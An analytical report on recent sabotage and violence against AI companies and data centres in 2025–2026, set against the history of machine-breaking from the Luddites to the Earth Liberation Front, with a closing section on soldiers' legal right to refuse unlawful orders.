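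The Berlin attack had the widest effects, causing a blackout in January that affected 100,000 people (Koch-Klaucke, 2026, *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin*). The Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"), an anarchist network that has carried out at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure since 2011, claimed responsibility. Its best-known attack, in 2024, stopped production at Tesla's factory outside Berlin for several days, which Tesla said cost several hundred million euros. On 16 July, Koch-Klaucke reported that federal police had checked hundreds of tips about the blackout without a breakthrough. Four days later, Mandurino (2026), in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, reported in the same newspaper that investigators had apparently identified suspects, though that is still far from a charge or conviction.

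The investigation into an earlier Berlin attack has also moved slowly. In September 2025, arsonists cut power to the Adlershof technology park and tens of thousands of households, causing tens of millions of euros in damage. A year later, police and prosecutors were still investigating four people, according to dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026).

On 5 October 2026, another fire damaged power cables in Marzahn, in eastern Berlin, and cut power to 19 businesses until generators took over that morning. In a statement, a previously unknown group, Kinder des Zorns ("Children of Wrath"), said it was targeting three companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. taz's *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* reports that the group mentioned the effect of January's blackout on residents. The group claimed not to have acted lightly and said other forms of protest had failed.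 Investigators consider the statement authentic, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *Starkstromkabel in Marzahn in Brand gesetzt*, and the state security police have taken over the case.

The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of attacking Altman's home, is further along. Prosecutors allege that he also went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that California charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. Those charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors also charged him with damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes incendiary bombs.

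Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder to win a billionaire's support. In July she said he had been in acute psychosis at the time. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but his lawyers were not seeking it then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that hearing, prosecutors have to show only that there is enough evidence for a trial.

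Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's property. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, wrote that it was unclear whether the shot had anything to do with Altman, so it does not belong in a count of attacks on AI.

In September 2026, vandals damaged the Montreal offices of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and a nearby building belonging to another AI company. Police believed that about ten people took part. They questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes police describing only smashed windows and graffiti, although its headline suggests that the vandals went through the laboratory. One slogan read "burn the data centers". The attack counts as sabotage rather than ordinary vandalism only if the group meant to disrupt the laboratory's work.

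### Cells, online milieus and individuals

An anarchist cell is typically a handful of people who trust each other, attack something and then publish an anonymous statement, called a communiqué. Kinder des Zorns posted its communiqué on Indymedia, a left-wing website. Anyone can sign a communiqué with any name, so different people may have carried out two attacks claimed by the Vulkangruppe, and an existing group may start using a new name.

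Communiqués are usually the best evidence of why a cell acted, but cells also write them for publicity. The Vulkangruppe was attacking railways and power lines years before most people had heard of AI data centres. A communiqué alone can't establish whether the group sincerely objects to the electricity that AI uses or has added a topical reason for doing what it already did.

Cells mostly attack property, and Lubrano notes that left-wing and anarchist attacks in Europe seldom cause casualties. But a long power cut in January can kill someone who depends on electric heating or medical equipment, and people who knowingly take that risk are endangering lives as well as damaging property. Kinder des Zorns mentioned the residents, which suggests that criticism about endangering people reaches these circles, even if it did not stop the group.

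Online communities have no formal membership and no one who can give orders. The Soufan Center, a security think tank, surveyed anti-AI posts and found that a small but growing number were violent. Threats to sabotage data centres were the most common, and some of the most threatening posts were about local planning decisions. After the attack on Altman's home, a small number of people posted messages supporting the suspect, far fewer than had supported Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024.

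Most people who call for violence online will never act on it, but online communities can still give those who do approval, ideas and sometimes practical knowledge. The man arrested in Rome allegedly ran an Instagram account called Nature_Pilled, which had more than 200,000 followers, and used it to encourage attacks and share instructions for making weapons. The follower count doesn't show how many of them wanted violence.

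Lubrano puts the Indianapolis and San Francisco attackers in a third category, people without ties to a particular ideology or network. For Indianapolis this is largely a guess, because he identifies no suspect. The San Francisco case is better documented but still unclear. The Soufan Center writes that the suspect "regularly posted" on PauseAI's server, but the group's own count of his messages averages fewer than two a month.

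Police also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Even if he acted alone, he had been exposed to other people's ideas. In a podcast interview months earlier, he had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Mangione.

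The Montreal vandals don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Ten people who smash windows together must have coordinated somehow, but they could be an established group or friends who planned it that afternoon.

### Similar targets without a common plan

The Rome arrest, the shooting in Indianapolis, the attacks in Pisa and Bourges and the firebombing in San Francisco all fell within eight days. Lubrano sees this as convergence, in which people who don't work together choose similar targets, and thinks it would be misleading to treat it as a coordinated campaign. The incidents were spread across three countries, and the people behind them had different aims. The date of the Rome arrest also reflects when the authorities chose to act.

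Lubrano accepts that there is some coordination, but it can be very loose. In spring 2025, anarchist blogs circulated a call titled "Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla", and people then attacked dealerships in cities including Toulouse, Rome and Dresden. Nobody needed to assign the targets or know who would attack them. The campaign coincided with lawful protests against Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, which made it harder for outsiders to tell the two apart. The attacks in Pisa and Bourges may also have been loosely coordinated, since anarchists claimed both within a day of each other and for much the same reasons.

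Data centres attract people with different grievances. An anarchist may see a tool of surveillance, an environmentalist a waste of electricity, and someone who fears extinction the place where companies train dangerous models. People may also choose a data centre because they have heard about an attack on one.

However, Lubrano's list is limited as evidence for convergence. He collects attacks on technology, so the targets would resemble each other whether or not groups were converging. Following particular groups over many years would give better evidence. It would show convergence if groups that used to attack banks or police stations had switched to data centres, whereas the Vulkangruppe has changed much less if it is still attacking power lines but giving a new reason.

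The two explanations also predict different effects from arrests. If one organisation directed the attacks, catching its members in Berlin should reduce attacks elsewhere, but arrests would have much less effect if the attackers were strangers who had each chosen the same target for their own reasons.

### How well the framework fits the evidence

Veilleux-Lepage presents his framework as theoretical. He does not test it against a representative set of cases or, as the Counter Extremism Project notes, try to predict how often violence will happen. An obvious difficulty for the framework is that grievances are common and attacks are extremely rare. According to Pew, half of American adults, or roughly 130 million people, are more concerned than excited about AI. Even if only one in a hundred of them has a serious grievance, that is 1.3 million people, while the list above contains two attacks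 in the United States.

He answers that grievances are necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient, and that other processes determine which few people act. This is reasonable, but it makes the framework hard to refute. The three domains cover work, government, family, health and identity, so it is difficult to think of an attacker who would fall outside all of them. Most of the population also has grievances in these domains, so neither the police nor anyone else can use them to identify who might become violent.

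The accountability gap is a more specific explanation and so easier to test, but the known cases support it only weakly. In Indianapolis, Gibson had supported the data centre. If that is why someone shot at his house, the attacker blamed an identifiable person for a decision that person had made, and no gap was involved. The suspect in San Francisco allegedly carried a list of AI executives, whom he apparently held responsible for a disaster that hadn't happened. Neither case involves a known victim of an automated decision who couldn't find out who had made it.

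The Meudon arson fits better because the arsonists blamed a data-centre company for distant military operations, and for people near Paris, a building site is much easier to reach than those who run a war. But attackers can shift blame from a system to a person even without an accountability gap created by AI. Kaczynski sent bombs to people he saw as representatives of a system long before algorithms could refuse insurance claims.

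Testing the claim that attackers move to softer targets would require a record of when companies increased protection and what happened next. The Soufan Center thinks its online survey already shows this shift, because angry posters often target local officials. But people may threaten a councillor simply because the councillor is deciding on the data centre. Someone shot at Gibson's house four days before the attack on Altman's home, so the shooting can't have been a response to any security that executives added after that attack. It could still have been a response to earlier precautions.

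It is also uncertain whether people turn violent because lawful remedies have failed. Kinder des Zorns made this argument after burning power cables, but it had a motive to claim that it had no choice. The local votes of November 2026 offer a better test. If blocked remedies contribute to violence, threats and attacks against officials should become rarer in places where voters won limits on data centres than in similar places where councils approved projects over residents' objections.

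A larger obstacle is the lack of a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks. Lubrano says that researchers have often put such attacks in other categories, and that many have classed even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. According to Europol, left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, but these percentages include attacks that had nothing to do with technology. They also depend on how many attacks jihadists and others carried out, so the share can rise even when left-wing and anarchist attacks fall. Lubrano may be right that there has been a quiet escalation over the past fifteen years, but some of the apparent rise could come from journalists and researchers paying more attention after the attack on Altman's home.

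A useful database of attacks would apply one fixed rule for what counts to the years before and after ChatGPT, and would include foiled plots. Researchers who search old records for anti-technology motives will tend to find them, so at least two people should code each case without seeing each other's decisions. The database should also record how many data centres existed each year, because if the number of data centres and the number of attacks both double, the risk to each data centre hasn't changed.

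To explain why one aggrieved person turns to violence and another doesn't, researchers would have to compare attackers with peaceful people who had similar grievances. Even a complete list of attacks would not be enough. If the framework is right, the attackers should more often have suffered harm from AI, failed to find out who was responsible and run out of lawful options. If the two groups had similar experiences with AI and differed mainly in other ways, such as mental illness or previous contact with violent groups, the accountability gap would explain little.

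Researchers could test part of the theory by describing the same harmful decision to all participants, naming the responsible official to only half of them, and asking everyone whom they blame and whether they would excuse an attack. If concealing the name did not shift blame to executives or buildings, the main mechanism would be in doubt. If it did, the result would show that blame can shift, but not that people would commit violence, which is very different from excusing it in a survey.

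### Do warnings of extinction radicalise people?

After the attack on Altman's home, some people online blamed "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who think AI could wipe out humanity. Some evidence supports a connection. According to court filings, Moreno-Gama wrote about "impending extinction". The Soufan Center traces his online writing from an interest in AI safety, to fear for humanity's survival, to approval of martyrdom.

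Fear of extinction also differs from other grievances because its stakes have no limit. A person angry about an electricity bill can see that burning down a house would be far worse than the bill. Someone who believes a few executives are about to kill eight billion people may think almost any crime would be justified if it stopped them. The warning doesn't recommend violence, but a reader who becomes convinced that nobody will act in time, and that violence would work, can conclude on their own that it is justified.

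The weakest part of this reasoning is the belief that violence would work. Killing one chief executive would leave his company's models, staff and competitors in place, and would probably make it harder to win public support for a pause. People who take the risk of extinction seriously therefore have a strong practical reason to reject violence, as well as a moral one. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned the attack on the day it happened.

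Nolan also argues that the doomers shouldn't be blamed because hostility to AI is much broader than fear of extinction. A Gallup poll found that the share of Generation Z, roughly those in their teens and twenties, who feel angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year. Gallup attributed this to fears about entry-level jobs. AI companies have also spent years warning that their products could cause mass unemployment, help people build biological weapons or even end humanity, so the public would still hear about extinction if campaigners went quiet. But executives usually add that their own company can manage the danger, while campaigners often say that the executives are the danger, and an attacker could more easily use the campaigners' version to pick a victim.

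Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he was psychotic, which complicates the dispute further. If he was, he might have built a delusion around whatever frightening idea was at hand. Warnings about AI would then have influenced whom he attacked more than whether he attacked anyone. People in a psychotic state can still make plans, so psychosis is compatible with an FBI official's description of the attack as "planned, targeted and extremely serious". A trial may not settle whether he would have attacked anyone if he had never read about AI, because the court has to decide what he did and intended.

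Of the seven attacks in the table, only the one in San Francisco had fear of human extinction from AI as a reported motive. That is a small share, but people who fear extinction may also be a small share of those who oppose AI, and nobody has counted either group well enough to say whether they are more violent than the rest. Warnings of extinction can probably give a motive and a target to someone who is already close to violence. There is much less reason to think that they bring ordinary readers close to violence, and a single case in which the suspect's state of mind is still disputed can't show that they do.

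## Earlier campaigns against machines and what became of them

It is too early to know how the attacks of 2025 and 2026 will end, but older campaigns against machines have had time to succeed or fail. In early nineteenth-century England, whole trades and villages broke machines that threatened their livelihoods. From the late 1970s, individuals and small secret groups attacked computers, laboratories and the people who worked in them.

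### The Luddites

English workers were breaking machines long before the Luddites. Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* traces the practice to 1675, when silk weavers in Spitalfields, London, spent four days smashing and burning looms that let one man do the work of nearly twenty. Sometimes the workers had no objection to the machine and only wanted to hurt its owner. Miners on strike near Newcastle in 1789, for example, destroyed pithead gear they needed for their own jobs.

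The first Luddites were framework knitters, who made stockings in and around Nottingham on frames that many of them rented from merchants called hosiers. They wanted better piece rates, payment in cash instead of goods, and an end to the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship. They did not want to abolish the stocking frame, which was about two hundred years old, but they objected to cheap stockings cut from cloth made on larger frames. Textile workers had already tried lawful remedies, but in 1809 Parliament repealed the old apprenticeship rules in the woollen trades despite a petition said to carry more than 130,000 signatures.

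In February 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops, removed a part called the jack-wires from the frames and left them in local churches, to be returned if the hosiers met their demands. The hosiers refused, and on the night of 11 March a crowd destroyed about 60 frames. A promise of higher rates then calmed the unrest for some months. In November, attackers forced their way into a hosier's house in Bulwell, even though one of them had been shot dead, and broke all the wide frames but left the standard ones.

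The Luddites worked in small, disguised groups and claimed to follow a fictional leader, Ned or General Ludd. They relied on their neighbours' silence, since a village usually knew who had been out at night. Hosiers and officials in Nottingham offered a £2,000 reward for information, but popular support for the Luddites undermined it. The attacks continued for a while even after Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from 14 years' transportation to death.

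By early 1812 the movement had reached Yorkshire, where croppers attacked the shearing frames that were replacing them. Croppers were skilled workers who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand. About 300 people wrecked a mill near Wakefield on 9 April. Three days later, soldiers and Luddites exchanged fire at William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. Other Luddites then murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market. In Lancashire the attacks on power looms merged with food riots and radical politics.

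The government eventually stationed about 12,000 troops in the Luddite counties, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Repression probably broke the Yorkshire movement by removing its leaders and frightening the other members. But trade was also recovering after the government lifted wartime restrictions in 1812, and food prices fell in 1813. The last large attack came in June 1816, when a gang destroyed more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon, and the authorities hanged several of the attackers.

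The campaign did not save the croppers. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), cites figures showing that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817. Lancashire's weavers broke power looms again in 1826, which suggests that the first campaign had resolved little there either.

### What did the Luddites want?

"Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology, and most historians think this is unfair to the original Luddites. Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1952 that machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot", a way for workers without strong unions to put pressure on an employer. E. P. Thompson thought it was more political, and that some northern Luddites belonged to a revolutionary underground. Malcolm Thomis, writing in 1970, answered that their grievances were industrial and that historians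 should not mistake them for revolutionaries.

Later scholars have looked more closely at particular places and documents. Kevin Binfield studied the Luddites' threatening letters and found appeals to religion, custom and community much like those in letters from earlier protests. Matthew Roberts found that the movement in the East Midlands was more rural than urban, and argued that it was one of the last episodes of an older kind of protest. He also found little sign of trade unionism or appeals to the law in the villages, although both mattered in Nottingham.

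Different aims in different regions would explain much of the dispute. Hobsbawm's account fits Nottinghamshire, where men broke one kind of frame and left another alone. It fits Yorkshire less well, because the shearing frame did the croppers' job and better terms for its use would not have helped them. The croppers had a specific reason to oppose this technology and showed no wish to abolish machines in general, but their opposition makes it too simple to say that the Luddites were never against technology. Raids for weapons and reports of secret oaths point to aims beyond wages, though much of the evidence for a planned rising comes from spies, who had reasons to exaggerate.

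### The Swing Riots

The threshing machine separated grain from husks, a job that labourers had done by hand in winter and that could provide up to half of their income for the season. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. Farmers in many places had used threshing machines for decades without any organised opposition, as Griffin points out. Then, in 1830, the harvest was poor and labourers faced the prospect of a hard winter.

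The riots began in Kent that August and spread to 45 counties. Farm labourers and village craftsmen broke machines, burned barns and ricks, and marched from farm to farm demanding higher wages. They also sent letters signed "Captain Swing", a fictional leader like General Ludd. The riots had no central organisation. Aidt, Leon and Satchell argue in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* that one riot helped to set off others nearby.

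Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage. The government was slow to react, but then sent in the army and set up a special commission that passed 252 death sentences, most of which were not carried out. According to the encyclopedia article *Machine Breaking*, 19 people were executed, 481 were transported and more than 700 went to prison. The article gives a total of 1,400 incidents, while more recent research has found over 3,000 by searching more court records and newspapers and extending the count to 1832.

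#### Did the machines cause the riots?

Historians have also blamed the riots on poverty, the loss of common land, the system of poor relief and Irish immigration. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually because a farm that had one was for sale. They added machines listed in official farming surveys and compared the result with records of riots in 9,674 parishes.

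Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. With controls for population, occupations, the ratio of men to women and distance from the first riot, each additional machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

This doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. The economists therefore looked at soil, which unrest couldn't affect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. If parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, and soil affected riots only through the machines, then the machines caused the extra riots.

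Parishes made up entirely of heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. From this, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots. That can't be literally true, because their data contain about 600 machines and 3,000 riots, and 600 machines at 6.4 riots each would have caused about 3,800.

The likely explanation is that most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had an advertisement for one. If only about one machine in nine was advertised, the effect of each machine would be closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large.

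Another possible problem is that wheat farms needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, so labourers in wheat districts might have rioted in a bad year even without machines. Caprettini and Voth found no link between soil and unrest before 1830, which is evidence against this, but soil could still have had a direct effect that appeared only in a crisis. In an earlier version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017, revised 2019), they calculated that such an effect would have to explain about three-quarters of the link between soil and riots before their estimate lost statistical significance. The machines were therefore probably a major cause of the riots, although the size of their effect is much less certain.

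Machines also caused more unrest where labourers had few other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families used to keep a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons don't use the soil method, and the economists call them suggestive.

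#### Did breaking machines delay them?

Hobsbawm thought the labourers of 1830 were the most successful machine-breakers, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Voth and Caprettini tested this in a working paper, using advertisements for threshing and mowing machines from eight sample years between 1832 and 1853 to compare parishes at different distances from a machine-breaking riot. A parish at an average distance had adopted 42% more machinery than a parish where a riot took place, and had about a third more inventors who registered patents in the decade after the riots.

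The published article leaves both results out of its main text, so they are provisional. The machinery result also depends on advertisements, and a farmer whose neighbour's barn had burned down might well have bought a threshing machine and kept quiet about it. In that case the riots would have reduced advertising more than the use of machines. Still, the result agrees with Hobsbawm's conclusion from other evidence, and a local delay of some years is believable.

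Earlier protests had similar effects. Griffin reports that riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 prevented spinning jennies, which spin several threads at once, from being widely used there until the late 1780s. In Wiltshire, a campaign of strikes and arson in 1802 made most clothiers put off using new finishing machines for several years. The machines eventually came into use in both counties.

The Swing Riots faded for several reasons. The trials frightened people, but Voth and Caprettini think the return of farm work in spring 1831 did much to end the unrest. Political reform followed in 1832, and some economists argue that fear of further riots helped it through Parliament. The reform gave the vote to more of the middle class but not to farm labourers, so it can't have satisfied many of the rioters.

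### Small groups and a lone bomber

The later campaigns had far fewer members and much wider aims. CLODO was a French group whose name stood for a committee to "liquidate or divert" computers and is also slang for a tramp. Between 1980 and 1983 it attacked computer companies and offices around Toulouse, including those of Philips, CII-Honeywell-Bull and Sperry-Univac. The group said in its statements that its members worked with computers and objected to their use for surveillance, control and war. Police never publicly identified any members, so nobody can check whether they did work with computers. The attacks stopped after 1983. France had already passed a data-protection law in 1978, and in the years after the attacks the state put millions of terminals for Minitel, an early online service, into French homes.

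Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, lived alone in a cabin in Montana and sent or planted 16 bombs. They killed three people and injured 23, according to Lubrano. He wanted a revolution against industrial society, and wrote to newspapers as "we", as though he led a group. Working alone kept him hidden for 17 years. In 1995 he promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published his manifesto, and the *Washington Post* printed it. His brother recognised its ideas and style and went to the FBI, which arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

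The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) began in England in 1992 and soon spread to the United States. It had no leader or membership list. Small cells chose their own targets and claimed the attacks in the ELF's name. The targets included logging companies, car dealers, housing developments and laboratories that worked on genetically modified plants. In 1998 one cell burned buildings at the Vail ski resort in Colorado, causing $12 million of damage. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* counts at least 189 attacks over three decades by the ELF and the closely related Animal Liberation Front, none of them fatal. An FBI official told Congress of more than 600 crimes between 1996 and early 2002 alone, presumably because the FBI included much smaller acts of vandalism.

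HSToday describes these groups as non-violent, although arson can endanger lives. The ELF's American cells lost most of their strength after the FBI persuaded a former member to record conversations with his old friends. Arrests began in December 2005 as part of Operation Backfire, and prosecutors offered shorter sentences to defendants who testified against others.

Individualists Tending to the Wild appeared in Mexico in 2011 with parcel bombs aimed at nanotechnology researchers, and people using its name later claimed attacks in Chile and Argentina. In 2017 a parcel bomb injured Óscar Landerretche, the chairman of Chile's state copper company, at his home. In 2019 Chilean police arrested a man over that attack and others. The group's early ideas were close to Kaczynski's, but he rejected the group in 2012. It came to regard all humans as enemies and said it had no hope of winning. HSToday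 reports that the group also falsely claimed responsibility for several murders in the United States, so its list of attacks is unreliable.

Other extremists disowned the group, and its contempt for the public and promise of nothing but defeat would have made recruiting hard. Repression hardly explains its decline. The arrest in Chile probably contributed there, but anyone could use the group's name.

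### Did popular support make a difference?

| Campaign | Support | Main period | People killed by campaigners | Effect on the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Strong in many textile villages and towns | 1811–1816 | At least one, a mill owner | Little lasting effect |
| Swing Riots | Labourers and craftsmen across 45 counties | August 1830 – April 1831 | None known | Probably a local delay |
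| CLODO | No visible public support | 1980–1983 | None | None visible |
| Kaczynski | None during the bombings | 1978–1995 | Three | None visible |
| ELF | A radical fringe of environmentalists | 1996–2005 in the US | None known | Some research destroyed or set back |
| Individualists Tending to the Wild | A few small networks | From 2011 | At least one, by its own claim | None visible |

The campaigns with popular support were brief and intense. Thousands of people took part, which made the campaigns hard to ignore but also meant the courts could punish many people. The authorities killed far more machine-breakers than the machine-breakers killed opponents. Small cells and lone attackers could last for years because few people knew enough to betray them. Kaczynski was caught because he had his manifesto published, and the Earth Liberation Front's cells were caught because a member informed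 on the others.

Wide support also restrained violence to some extent. Labourers who had to live beside a farmer, and who wanted him to hire them in the spring, had good reason not to kill him, unlike a man posting bombs to strangers. This pattern did not always hold. Horsfall's murderers came from a movement with many sympathisers, while CLODO had few and killed nobody.

Six campaigns are too few to show that machine-breaking works when the community backs it, and they differ in too many other ways. Threshing machines were an easy target for economic reasons. The radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, argued after the riots that the machines were hardly profitable, since the parish had to support the men they put out of work. If he was right, a modest risk of arson could persuade a farmer to go back to hand threshing. Mechanical shears saved Yorkshire's clothiers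 much more money, and the croppers lost despite their community's support.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Luddites usually targeted local men who could meet at least some of their demands. When the hosiers offered better rates in March 1811, most of the frame-breaking stopped. Some opponents of AI also make demands of people who can meet them, such as the screenwriters who won limits on its use in their contract, or residents who want a council to refuse a data centre. But no single company can grant what people who fear human extinction want.

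Breaking a machine was also more effective in 1811, because the owner had to pay for a new one, which a small employer might not be able to afford. An AI model is a file, and its developer can keep copies in several places, so damaging a building doesn't destroy the model. The difference is limited, though, because the Luddites couldn't destroy the design of the shearing frame either, and any competent workshop could build another.

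State support for machines is not new. Britain sent soldiers to protect mills and threatened frame-breakers with death while it was at war with France. Governments now have a further reason to protect AI, because their armed forces use it. They also fear that a rival will get ahead, much as clothiers in Wiltshire did when they put off adopting machines that their competitors in Yorkshire were using. The delay in Wiltshire did not stop the technology elsewhere.

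Today's machine-breakers have less economic leverage than the labourers of 1830 did. Companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres clearly expect large returns, and they can afford guards, insurance and repairs. An attack that would have ruined a small farmer might delay them by a few weeks. Lawful opposition can still change where they build, as the local votes of 2026 showed, without putting anyone's life at risk.

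The Swing research may be more useful for judging how much anger to expect. Threshing machines quickly took away the main winter work of a very large group of labourers and offered almost nothing in return. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with later automation, which affected smaller groups, such as telephone operators, more gradually and often created skilled jobs. If AI replaces many kinds of office work within a few years, the situation could look more like 1830. But labourers near a growing town rioted much less than others, so much would depend on whether people who lost their jobs could find new ones.

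## When a soldier may refuse, and what changes if AI produced the order

Unlike the machine-breakers of 1811 and 1830, who knew they were committing crimes, a soldier who refuses an order may not know whether he is committing one, because a judge decides afterwards whether the order was lawful. Lawmakers wrote the rules on refusal for orders from one person to another, and no court seems to have applied them yet to an order from software.

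### What American law requires

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the US armed forces, makes it a crime to wilfully disobey a lawful order from a superior commissioned officer (Article 90) or to disobey a lawful order from another member of the armed forces (Article 92). Maurer points out in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (2026) that the code doesn't define an unlawful order. The Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for military trials, gives some tests of whether an order is lawful. The officer must have authority to give the order, the order must relate to a military duty, and it must not violate the recipient's legal rights.

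A court can infer that an order to perform a military duty was lawful, and anyone who disobeys it does so, in the manual's words, "at the peril of the subordinate". The judge decides whether the order was lawful, and a sincere belief that it wasn't is little help if the judge disagrees. Maurer (2024) explains in *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency* that conscience, religion and personal philosophy don't excuse disobeying a superior officer's lawful order either. The maximum sentence under Article 90 is five years in prison, or death in time of war.

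The inference of lawfulness does not cover a manifestly unlawful order, which is one that a person of ordinary sense and understanding would recognise as illegal. Ney (2020), then the Defense Department's general counsel, cited the department's Law of War Manual in writing that all American service members must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. One of the manual's examples is an order to fire on shipwrecked people, according to *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from the Washington watchdog group POGO.

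A court martial can convict a soldier of a crime he committed by obeying an order, but failing to refuse is not a crime in itself. In 1968, Lieutenant William Calley's platoon killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley said his captain had ordered it, which the captain denied. The court convicted Calley of murder because even the most ignorant man in the army would have known such an order was illegal, as Ford (2017) recounts in *When Can a Soldier Disobey an Order?*.

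A soldier's legal position therefore depends on how obvious the illegality is.

| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Guilty of disobedience |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Has a defence, unless he knew it was unlawful | Not guilty, if the judge agrees that it was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | Guilty of any crime he commits by obeying | Not guilty, and the court doesn't infer that the order was lawful |

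When an order is unlawful but not obviously so, obeying is much safer than refusing. A soldier who obeys has a defence even if a judge later finds that the order was unlawful, while one who refuses depends on a judge agreeing with him and may lose his post long before the ruling. POGO adds that the chain of command that gave the order also leads the prosecution.

Army doctrine advises soldiers who are unsure about an order to ask what it means and, if there is time, to consult a lawyer. Consulting a lawyer works only if military lawyers feel free to give unwelcome advice. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, fired the most senior lawyers in the Army and the Air Force, saying that they would be "roadblocks".

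### Nuremberg and the Rome Statute

After the Second World War, German defendants at Nuremberg argued that they had only followed orders. The tribunal refused to treat this as an automatic defence, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Has It Wrong* (2025) traces that principle into American law. The United Nations' International Law Commission restated it in 1950 as Principle IV, under which a person who commits an international crime under orders is still responsible if he really had a moral choice.

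Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient. Someone accused of a war crime can plead superior orders as a defence, but only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence is never available for those. The United States has not joined the court.

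Both rules concern people who obeyed orders. They give a soldier a strong reason to refuse an order to commit an atrocity, but no court to turn to if his own army prosecutes him for refusing.

### Ehren Watada

First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal. The military judge would not let him argue this at his court martial, because sending troops abroad is a political decision that American courts generally won't review. The trial ended without a verdict in February 2007 because of a procedural problem, and a federal court later stopped the army from trying him again on the main charge. He was never convicted, and the army discharged him in 2009 under "other than honorable" conditions.

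Ford, a former military prosecutor, thinks Watada was bound to fail because both sides had a plausible case about the president's war powers, and an order is not "palpably illegal" when lawyers can reasonably disagree about it. Captain Nathan Smith tried a less risky approach in 2016. He obeyed an order to deploy to Kuwait for the campaign against Islamic State, but sued. The judge dismissed his case for the same reason.

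A soldier who objected to his government's general policy of using AI to choose targets would probably get the same answer as Watada and Smith. He would stand a better chance if he objected to an order to attack a particular target.

German soldiers need not obey an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* contrasts this test with the narrower American one. In 2003 a German major, Florian Pfaff, stopped working on military software because he feared it might support the Iraq war. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him, ruling that the constitution protected his freedom of conscience. Watada objected to the same war, but his conscience did not count as a defence in court.

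### The November 2025 video

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, released a video addressed to serving personnel. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said in it, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." The video didn't name any illegal orders, but President Donald Trump had by then sent National Guard troops into several American cities and begun lethal strikes on boats that his administration said were smuggling drugs.

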